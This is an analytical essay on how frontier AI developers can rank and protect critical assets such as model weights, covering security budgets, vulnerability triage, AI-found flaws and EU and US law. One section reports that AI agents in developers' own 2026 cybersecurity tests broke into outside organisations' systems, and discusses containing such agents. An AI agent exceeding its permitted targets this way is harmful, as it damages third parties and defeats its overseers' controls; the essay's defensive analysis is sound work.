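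Critics can fairly object that such spending subsidises some of the richest companies in the world. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A company with that much money can afford to protect its own models, and it may delay doing so if it expects the government to pay. The government could charge developers rent for using a public facility, so that taxpayers fund the first design but not the everyday protection of private property.

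Sharing a facility also creates security risks. If separate facilities cost five developers $60 million each, one shared facility might cost $150 million, or $30 million each. But an intruder who defeated its common defences could reach all five companies' models. Rivals would also have to trust the barriers separating their systems.

Mandates address competition directly because every company under the same law has to pay. But the burden would be unequal, since a security programme costing $80 million would be 0.6% of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses and 80% of the budget of a developer that spends $100 million a year. A mandate that applied to every developer could drive out all but the largest. Regulators could avoid most of this by tying the duty to how dangerous a model is, so that a small company with a harmless model would have few obligations. A small company with a dangerous model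 would still have to pay, share a facility or stop, and its size seems a poor reason to exempt it.

The objection that strict security slows research is harder to answer. IFP's reply is "optionality", which means preparing the tools and buildings now without requiring anyone to use them until a model becomes important enough. Preparation alone should slow research very little, but it protects nothing until a company moves its model into such a building, and researchers will then face the restrictions. IFP suggests that a pilot facility could take in models whose importance became clear only after training, but a thief might already have a copy by then.

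### Putting four measures in order

The invented company can still do a good deal without public money. Suppose it has estimated the cost of four measures. The last is a small hardened building for storing and running the finished weights, because a hardened site for its whole training cluster would cost far more. The estimate of avoided loss for each measure assumes that the company takes only that one.

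| Measure | Cost | Expected loss avoided each year | Avoided per dollar | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unneeded copies and access | $2 million | $40 million | $20 | 2 months |
| Limit outgoing data | $8 million | $50 million | $6.25 | 6 months |
| Insider-risk programme | $10 million | $30 million | $3 | 9 months |
| Hardened facility | $60 million | $80 million | $1.33 | 36 months |

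Removing copies and access ranks first by a wide margin. It also makes the second measure easier, since the company then needs to limit outgoing data from only the environments that remain. The ranking leaves out some benefits. For example, the insider-risk programme would also help protect algorithmic insights, which might justify moving it up.

The avoided losses add up to $200 million, the whole of the expected loss, but the company would not be perfectly safe. The measures overlap, because a spy whom the insider-risk programme catches cannot also be stopped by the limit on outgoing data. If each measure instead removes its share of whatever risk is left (20%, 25%, 15% and 40%), the calculation is

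$200 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.6 ≈ $61 million

Together, the four would avoid about $139 million a year. The facility would contribute $41 million of that instead of $80 million, and would repay its cost about 18 months after opening.

The ranking is more reliable than the amounts. If the true chance of theft is 2% instead of 4%, all the avoided losses halve and the ranking stays the same. Removing copies would pay for itself within a year even if the chance were only 0.2%. Taken alone, the facility would do so only if the chance were at least 3%, but it will protect the weights for many years, so the company should not expect to recover the cost in one. A mistake about who is likely to attack would matter more, because the insider-risk programme might deserve to go second if most of the danger came from employees.

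### Starting the slowest measure in the first year

A company that worked down the table in order would finish the first three measures after 17 months and then start on the facility, which would open in month 53. If the company started the facility immediately, it would open in month 36. During the 17 months between those dates, the facility would prevent about $58 million of expected loss, nearly as much as it costs.

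A developer can start early and still pay most of the cost later. Suppose design and site selection take the first year and cost $4 million, and the other $56 million is spread evenly over the next two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three measures | $20 million | | |
| Hardened facility | $4 million | $28 million | $28 million |
| Total | $24 million | $28 million | $28 million |

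At the end of the first year the company can review its estimates and cancel the building if the case for it has weakened. It would then have wasted $4 million. If the project goes ahead, starting now gains $58 million, so the early start is worthwhile as long as the chance of going ahead is better than about one in fifteen.

The site needs an early decision because so much else depends on it, including the power supply, the distance to the public road and the people available to work there. Engineers can't finish the design or order long-delivery equipment until they know where the building will stand. A planner can find the deadline by working backwards:

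latest start = date needed − time to complete

If the company expects to need this protection for a model in 42 months, it has six months to start putting it in place. It can calculate this deadline before looking for vulnerabilities.

Formally verifying software, like constructing a building, can take years. It took five years for seL4, a small operating-system core, according to IFP's 2025 advice. IFP hopes AI tools will make such proofs much quicker. A company could reasonably wait for those tools before verifying minor software, but relying on them for its most secure facility would be risky.

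### What AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public contains some of the best recent figures on an AI developer's finances. Its operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Computing for training and running models took $7.33 billion of that, three times as much as in 2024. The remaining $5.32 billion included salaries and all other expenses. Both amounts probably include some security spending, because a company can pay for security through guards and engineers or through more expensive computing, but this breakdown does not list security separately.

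The filing gives more detail about threats. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it warns investors that state-sponsored hackers, employees and people hired under false identities could steal information about Anthropic's models, and that outsiders could press employees for secrets. These attackers broadly match RAND's OC3 and OC4 classes, but the filing doesn't give the cost of defending against them.

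Anthropic has said that it devotes 6% of its computing power to safety work, according to Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'*. That figure doesn't show how well a company guards its weights, because safety work also includes research on how models behave. According to the same article, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, although it expects the market to reward secure and trustworthy systems. This partly supports the economists' argument, since a company that cannot show a return on protecting others will find it hard to defend a larger budget.

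Less information is available about staff. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would build an in-house security team, set up an executive risk council and begin searching its offices for hidden surveillance devices. By the following spring it had confirmed that the team and the council existed, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, which didn't give costs, headcount or the number of people moved from other work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, thezvi reports. These figures are consistent with 2% of them working on security (about 106 people) or 10% (about 530).

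Most published timetables are plans written by outsiders. RAND estimates that companies could reach SL3 in six to 12 months, and the task force estimates that they could reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029. IFP's national effort would run for two to three years. These estimates would be much more useful if a company reported when it started and finished the work.

A developer could publish its total security spending, the number of full-time security staff, and whether it met last year's milestones, all without revealing which measures are unfinished. This information would not help a thief much, but it would let investors and regulators notice if a company's computing budget tripled while its security budget stayed the same.

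### How security plans go wrong

After a data breach, companies typically hire consultants and buy new hardware and software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015). A company may need these repairs, but the incident it noticed may not involve its greatest risk. Suppose someone steals a laptop from the invented company in the second year, and the board takes $10 million from the facility to pay for better laptops. If this delays the opening by six months, it adds about $20 million of expected loss. A separate reserve for incidents, perhaps $3 million a year, would let the company respond without taking money from its longest project.

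Milestones also slip when nobody is responsible for them. An insider-risk programme needs the personnel, legal and security departments, and each can spend months waiting for the others. For each measure, the company should name one person who controls the budget and has to explain any delay to the board. It should also agree in advance how to test that the measure is complete. For the limit on outgoing data, the test could be trying to send a dummy file the size of the compressed weights out of each environment.

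Even with a named owner, the incentives can be wrong. Gordon and Loeb left out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of security, but they could arise here. An executive whose bonus depends on launching the next model gains little from a facility that opens after he has changed jobs. The board can reduce the problem by approving the facility's budget for all three years at once and fixing a date to decide whether to continue or cancel.

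The damage from temporary exceptions is harder to notice. An engineer who needs to send a large dataset to a partner might ask the company to raise an outgoing limit from 1 megabit a second to 100 for a week. If nobody lowers it afterwards, an attacker could still steal the compressed weights in 11 hours instead of 46 days, while the company's records show the measure as complete. Every exception should therefore end automatically on a set date, and any renewal should need approval from someone outside the team requesting it. A company that grants five 30-day exceptions a month will have about five open at any time, but if none of them ends, it will have 60 after a year.

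## Assessing vulnerabilities once the assets are known

A company with thousands of machines will never run out of weaknesses to find, so a vulnerability assessment can go on for as long as somebody pays for it. The critical list and the inventory from the earlier work limit its scope. Assessors judge how serious a finding is by the harm that losing the asset would cause, and they use the protection targets to decide when to stop. The invented company wants its weights to reach SL3 first, so the first assessment can end when the assessors can no longer find a route that a criminal gang or an insider could use. Any route that only a state could use goes on the list for SL4.

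### Tracing routes to each asset

Assessors start at the model weights and work back through the accounts and machines that can read them. They also start from the positions an attacker might hold and determine how far the attacker could get from each one.

| Starting position | What it reaches first | Controls to test on the way to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | Public website and customer services | Separation of public and internal networks |
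| Software supplier | Every machine that installs its updates | Checks on updates, limits on what the software can read |
| Researcher | Experiments on the cluster | Interface that lets researchers use a model but not copy it |
| Storage administrator | Encrypted weight files | Second person's approval, keys in someone else's hands |
| Cloud provider's technician | The machines themselves | Encryption during use, escorts, destruction of old disks |
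| AI coding assistant | Whatever its user's account can open | Narrower permissions for the assistant than for the user |

For inside roles, the assessor should use the same account and badge as a real employee, because a job description often leaves out access that somebody granted years ago and never removed.

The assessors then test whether each control works. They might try to copy a dummy file without the second approval, or ask the help desk to reset a colleague's password. If an alarm should go off, they time how long somebody takes to respond.

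They also check whether the controls could fail together. Suppose three controls protect the weights and each stops 90% of attempts. If they are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But if all three rely on the same identity provider, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking it over, the risk is at least 2%, or 20 times as high.

Tests of this kind have no agreed standard. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming, meaning realistic test attacks, second for cost-effectiveness among all the projects they ranked. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The study discloses these ties, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact ranks.

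Assessors rank each finding first by the most critical asset it helps an attacker reach, and then by how many working controls the attacker would still have to bypass. A moderate flaw in the backup program that reads the weights every night therefore ranks above a severe one in the canteen's booking system. Engineers can either repair the flaw or block the attacker's route to the asset, for example by removing the backup program's access. Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should then repeat the original attack, with some variations.

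The assessors' report is a guide to stealing the company's assets, so it needs the same protection as the most valuable asset it covers.

### Estimating what the map missed

Assessors will find machines, accounts and copies that nobody had listed. The company should add these to the inventory and can use them to estimate how much is still missing.

Suppose the company's own map shows 45 routes to critical assets. Testers who have not seen the map find 20 routes, and 18 of those are on it. If the testers were equally likely to find any route, the map covers about 90% of them:

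total routes ≈ 45 × 20 ÷ 18 = 50

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch carry a mark. This method suggests that the map missed about five routes, or a tenth of the total. Because the sample has only 20 routes, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. It is probably above a tenth, because routes that are hard for the company to notice are likely to be hard for the testers too.

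### Working through 20,000 findings

If a scan of the invented company's network returns 20,000 findings and its engineers can fix 500 a month, fixing them all would take 40 months.

Each finding includes a machine's name, so software can compare the whole list with the dependency map in minutes. The engineers can then fix the 300 findings that lie on the 45 known routes in about 18 days. They may be able to close some routes sooner. If 30 of the 45 pass through one administrator's console that the company can manage without for a while, switching it off closes those routes on the first day.

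The five missed routes are still open. If they average as many flaws as the other routes, about 33 of the remaining 19,700 findings are on them and have gone unnoticed.

| Findings still open | On known routes | On missed routes | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 33 | 19,667 |
| After 18 days | 0 | 33 | 19,667 |
| After a year, if repairs stop at day 18 | 0 | 33 | 19,667 |
| After a year, if repairs continue in random order | 0 | 23 | 13,977 |

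The first 18 days of work deal with 1.5% of all findings but 90% of those that lead to a critical asset. If the company stopped there, an attacker who found a missed route to a critical asset could use it indefinitely. General repair closes these routes even if nobody knows they exist, but two-thirds of the findings on them would still be open after a year.

The company can improve on random order by starting with machines that outsiders can reach and with updates that remove the same flaw from hundreds of machines at once. It should also keep looking for routes. If a second group of testers found three of the five missing routes, about 20 more findings would move to the front of the queue.

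### The case against a strict order

There are good arguments against requiring the company to finish its list of assets before it looks for any weaknesses.

Attackers often get in through systems that nobody considers important. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that exploiting software flaws had become the most common way in (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Credential abuse, the most common method a year earlier, accounted for only 13% of breaches, according to SecurityWeek (2026). These figures do not measure how important the entry systems were, but an intruder has little reason to start with the best-guarded machine.

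Many basic flaws also cost less to fix than to analyze. If an engineer needs half an hour to work out where a flaw could lead and ten minutes to install the update, then at $200 an hour the analysis costs $100 and the repair about $33. Ranking such flaws before fixing them would waste money even if the ranking were perfect.

The most serious objection to identifying assets first is that it takes too long. Federal agencies took years over their lists. Even if the invented company finishes its first list in ten weeks, attackers could exploit a known flaw well before then. Verizon says AI has cut the time they need to do so from months to hours, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The list may also be wrong, and the company might have learned more about its assets from a month of testing than from ten weeks of interviews.

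The usual reply is that basic repairs and the asset inventory can proceed in parallel, and only the costly assessment has to wait. A developer can require multifactor login, close old accounts and update internet-facing machines without a ranked list of assets. The engineers could fix about 1,150 findings in ten weeks. If inventory interviews took up a tenth of their time, they would fix about 115 fewer, a small reduction in exchange for learning which 300 matter most.

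A company needs to know its critical assets before it can sensibly choose which expensive tests to run. For example, if a full test of the defences around one asset, including attempts to enter the building and to recruit an employee, costs $500,000 and the company can afford four a year, it has to choose which four assets to test.

This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the strict order. It leaves the narrower claim that a company should know its critical assets before it commits scarce specialists or decides which repairs to put off. A developer that used an unfinished inventory as a reason to leave known flaws unfixed would be worse off than one with no inventory and a good repair team.

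### What AI changed about finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave early access to about 50 partners, many of whom maintain widely used software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in one version of its Firefox browser.

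Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details. If he is right about the other models, the ability to find vulnerabilities cheaply is more widespread than Anthropic's account suggests, and a company has even less reason to assume that attackers lack it.

Faster vulnerability discovery weakens the case for waiting until critical assets are identified before starting the search. When a thorough search needed months of specialists' time, it made sense to save it for those assets. A company with an AI tool that can search all of its code in days does not need to limit the search this way, and attackers may run the same search.

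People still have to check the findings and repair the flaws. Mythos searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. By May, Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, as high or critical. Many of the projects' maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

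Anthropic publishes running totals of open-source flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

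Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. The share of flaws known to be fixed doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic says it probably misses some fixes, because maintainers do not always announce them. Its records are also inconsistent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger around September and found 421 fixes on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check his comparison. The totals are good enough to show that reports are arriving much faster than known fixes, but not to give an exact rate.

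Anthropic says that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, which by May were 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. A planner who assumed that every flaw would be fixed in two weeks would be far too optimistic.

Repairs were already slowing before Mythos. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, in Verizon's 2025 data, the median time to fully patch flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully patched 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The Verizon report's lead author, Alex Pinto, told an audience in May: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." He advised organisations to instead reduce what attackers can reach.

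*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses figures from Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data and counts each flaw separately on each machine. The number of known-exploited flaws grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and organisations had still not fixed 35% of them, or 184 million, after 28 days. The median time from finding a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at nine days, whereas Verizon's figure of 43 days apparently measures how long an organisation takes to remove a flaw everywhere. Both figures can be right if engineers fix most machines quickly and take much longer over the last few. A developer should therefore find out which of its own machines take longest to fix, since a weight store that staff are afraid to restart could well be one of them. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automatic repair, which Qualys sells.

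### Why a flood of findings makes ranking more important

Suppose the invented company's scans normally turn up 400 new findings a month, and AI tools raise this to 4,000. If 1.5% lie on known routes to critical assets, as in the first scan, that is 60 a month instead of six. Engineers who can fix 500 findings a month can fix all 60 and 440 others. If they chose at random, they would fix one finding in eight and leave about 52 of the 60 open.

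Even with ranking, the general backlog would still grow by 3,500 findings a month. If the map misses a tenth of the routes, about seven findings a month that lead to critical assets would end up in that backlog, where they would wait longer and longer for repair. More findings therefore increase both the value of a good map and the danger of gaps in a poor one.

The AI's severity ratings can't replace the asset map. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers' ratings can't replace the map either, because maintainers don't know whether a particular company runs their software on its public website or where it stores its model weights.

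A developer can act on flaws found in its own code much faster than on those in other people's. Anthropic says that customers of its code-scanning tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own software. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' head start may have been all that companies such as Mozilla needed. When the flaw is in other people's software, the developer may have to block the route it opens to the asset and wait for a fix.

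### Gold Eagle and the federal ranking of flaws

The US government responded to the flood with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with private companies, which take part voluntarily. It collects and ranks reports of flaws and coordinates repairs, but mostly doesn't require them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day.

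ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) later described the programme more modestly, as a tool that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates before they enter CISA's existing system for coordinating disclosure. This is useful because backlogs of reports have forced some programmes to close, including the file-transfer tool cURL's, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. But sorting reports doesn't fix the vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

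CISA changed its own ranking in June. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) tells federal agencies to judge the urgency of each flaw by four questions:

- Can the public reach the machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Each of the four questions has two possible answers, which gives 16 combinations. Agencies must repair flaws with the most dangerous combinations within three days and check for intruders, according to the security company Tenable. They can defer low-risk flaws. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, says agencies have to follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026.

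A company can apply this ranking on its first day, because CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw. The ranking is therefore a good way to order basic repairs while the inventory is incomplete. However, none of the four questions covers what the machine is for. A flaw in the invented company's internal identity provider could rank low because the public can't reach it, even though an attacker could use it to reach the weights. The company should add a fifth question, whether the machine lies on a route to a critical asset, and let a "yes" override a low rank on the other four.

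### Test systems that can harm others

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (AI models that can take actions by themselves, such as running programs) had broken into the systems of outside organisations during the developer's own cybersecurity tests. These incidents did not depend on anyone stealing from either developer.

A developer that lists its assets by asking what a thief would want could easily leave out its test machines. They may hold no weights, because an agent running on them can call a model hosted elsewhere, and the developer could replace them in a day. The invented company might score them 1 for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same as the office network. They would score 3 for misuse, which its table does not include.

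The company should add the column and score it by the harm to others. It should also add "our systems attack somebody else" to its list of events it could not tolerate. It can then work back from that event to the test machines, the accounts and passwords that agents can use, the internet connections, and the staff who configure the tests.

The assessor then traces routes outwards as well as inwards. Before a test begins, somebody should attempt a harmless connection from the test machine to confirm that it cannot reach the internet, and should also try the switch that stops all the agents at once.

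The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted had recognised part of this problem. They ranked rules for what agents may do third among all projects for importance, and the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on fifth for cost-effectiveness. The 2026 incidents were attacks on other people's infrastructure, so a developer that guarded only against AI systems attacking the infrastructure they run on would still have missed them.

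Companies increasingly use AI agents to look for vulnerabilities, and an assessment by an agent could go wrong in the same way. A human tester will normally keep to a list of permitted targets. For an agent, the company should enforce the list with network controls that the agent cannot change, and record every connection it attempts.

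## Legal duties and the proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

The invented company has so far decided for itself which assets are critical and how well to protect them. Since 2025, a few laws have begun to limit that choice for the largest AI developers. These laws all treat the weights of unreleased models as needing protection, but they cover little else on the company's list of critical assets.

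### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the EU market. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If each of the invented company's 100,000 accelerators performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, its training run will pass that threshold on the third day.

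The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for such a model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission (2025) published the details in a code of practice in July of that year. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show they comply with the Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign, but the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

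A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal", which states the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, including the company's own staff. The company then adopts the measures in the code's appendix or justifies alternatives that achieve the same ends. For unreleased weights, the appendix calls for encryption, background checks on people who could gain access, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and a secure register of every device and location that stores them.

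The hypothetical company's inventory of 611 copies would meet most of the last requirement. But a register of stored weights could omit the identity provider and job scheduler, so the company should also keep its own dependency map.

The code covers training compute mainly as a place where someone could steal a model. Its security commitment concerns theft and unauthorised access or release, so it sets no limit on how long an attacker could keep a training cluster out of action. It also has no comparable list of measures for algorithmic insights.

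Following the code can create new copies of a company's algorithmic insights. Signatories send a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include information on any major changes in the risks that AI poses. The code's examples are new scaling laws, new model designs and more efficient training techniques, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. The law requires the AI Office to keep the information confidential, but the company should still give no more technical detail than the office needs and add the report to its inventory.

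The Model Report must also describe the Security Goal and the measures that meet it, and explain how far those measures follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 study of model weight security. The company attaches any independent security reviews where confidentiality allows. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models, and it would be convenient to renew the entries on its list of critical assets at the same time.

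The report is due only when the company puts the model on the market. Before then, the company must send the AI Office a framework describing its safety and security measures in general terms. The protection should cover the model's whole lifecycle, but the AI Office might not see the details until months after training. If the company never releases the model, the AI Office might not see them at all unless it asks.

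A company has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights. A report sent on the fifth day would be too late to stop a thief who needs 11 hours to copy the compressed weights, but it might give other developers time to check whether the same attacker has reached them.

### California, New York and Illinois

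California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The invented company's run would pass that compute threshold after 29 days. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of security.

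Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A spy could therefore copy the invented company's model and run it secretly for years without triggering this part of the definition. The European code would require a report within five days of the company discovering the theft.

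New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject.

| | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is critical | The code names unreleased weights, and the company chooses which attackers to withstand | The law names unreleased weights, and the company chooses how to protect them | Much as in California |
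| Compute | Covered where it could expose a model | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Insights | No specific measures | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Who checks | The AI Office, using company reports and outside reviews | The attorney general can sue | A new state office, and the attorney general can sue |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

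The European figures come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If the invented company had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum EU fine would be €60 million, about the price of its hardened facility. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the company's three cheapest measures would cost $20 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change a security budget, although a lawsuit could also damage the company's reputation.

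None of these laws requires a company to rank its assets. A developer could comply with all of them yet have no plan for a destroyed transformer and let every researcher read about every secret technique.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and impose fines. It can also commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

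Before the end of the month, the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

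The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers had not received requests because her officials were already in close contact with them. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* (2026) reports that the Commission had discussed cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not say whether either had received a formal request. A company that received no request may therefore be one the Commission already knew a good deal about.

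The Commission wrote to a surprisingly large number of companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Either many more companies now have them, or the Commission also wrote to companies with lighter duties. The same experts warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep focusing on the most advanced.

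By early December the Commission had apparently announced no findings or fines from the requests. A spokesman had described them as an information-gathering stage, so the lack of announced findings or fines is weak evidence about whether the companies' security is good.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Other industries have had security regulators for much longer. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US systems for enforcing security standards, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The founders of all seven systems believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

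The researchers identified four elements that such a system needs: an organisation with enough authority, money and expertise to run it; clear security requirements; a way to check whether companies meet them; and penalties, or benefits that the organisation can withdraw. Where any element was weak, compliance was lower and security gaps were more frequent.

By these criteria, the EU has requirements and penalties but may lack staff. The experts who led the drafting of its code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even if all 100 worked only on the companies that received the August requests, there would be about three per company. The experts also warned that the Commission would have to change how it recruits and pays to attract people whom AI companies also want. California's system is weakest on checking, because SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections.

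The industries that RAND studied differ from AI in ways that affect which lessons apply to it. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by weighing and counting what remains at a licensed site. Someone who steals model weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inspector would have to examine access logs and the register of copies. Health records are a closer comparison because a thief can also copy them unnoticed. However, US health privacy rules cover a huge number of hospitals, clinics and insurers, while AI security rules might cover a dozen developers. An AI regulator would need fewer inspectors, but each would have to understand unusually complicated systems that change every few months.

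Mitch and colleagues outline three possible systems for AI and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. The table gives their ratings.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Standards for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
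| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These judgements are about systems that do not exist yet and depend heavily on how capable the regulator would be. A badly staffed agency enforcing strict standards could easily achieve less than a well-run industry body.

Under the first option, a developer would register and assess its model, the government would assign the model to a risk tier, and the developer would then submit a security plan for approval. Homeland Security's former chemical programme followed much the same steps. The government would also run its own test attacks and could suspend a company's operations. This option suits unreleased weights because the greatest harm from their theft may fall on outsiders, and a company choosing its own tier would be tempted to pick a low one. Smaller risks,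 such as a short outage at a training cluster, mostly hurt the company, so regulators have less reason to intervene.

### What designation would change in the United States

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The federal government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, water, communications and information technology. Each has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, that coordinates between the sector's companies and the rest of the government.

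Designation gives a sector a stronger claim on federal help. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence among the benefits, many of them free.

Designation imposes few duties by itself. It doesn't require a company to list its assets, reach a particular security level or admit inspectors. The power industry's mandatory standards, for example, come from a separate law. The main new duty for AI companies would probably be to report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure.

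In August 2026 ARI urged the president to make AI a sector of its own. It based its case on four tests that CISA had proposed for judging new sectors:

- The assets must provide a common function. ARI argues that AI models, data centres, chip makers and delivery platforms together develop and run AI systems.
- Disruption must be able to do debilitating harm. A handful of companies make the models that banks, agencies and software developers rely on, so one compromised model could affect many of them.
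- Existing rules must leave a gap. ARI finds no authority that governs AI's risks on the necessary scale.
- The sector must benefit from coordination. ARI points to dangers that cross company boundaries, such as fibre cables and power lines that run along the same route.

The fourth argument is probably the strongest. A developer can map its dependencies as far as its own suppliers. But it may not know that two of its internet providers use the same building, or that the substation supplying its cluster also supplies its backup site. The Energy Department had a similar problem with the dams that powered some of its assets. A lead agency could bring the owners together and compare their maps if it had the staff and the companies trusted it with the information.

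### Objections to a separate AI sector

Much of the industry that ARI describes belongs to existing sectors, particularly information technology and communications. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the government would one day cover at least the most advanced models, but might do so through one of those sectors. He also said that the space and cloud computing industries had made similar requests.

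Before its 2024 review of critical infrastructure, the government considered making space a separate sector and decided against it. Officials said that a separate sector did not make sense because so many existing sectors already used space systems. ARI replies that other agencies already regulated space, whereas nobody has equivalent responsibility for AI. This distinction is reasonable, but part of ARI's evidence weakens it. The more thoroughly banks, power companies and the armed forces adopt AI, the more AI resembles space as a technology used across many sectors, and the more likely their existing regulators are to claim a share of the oversight.

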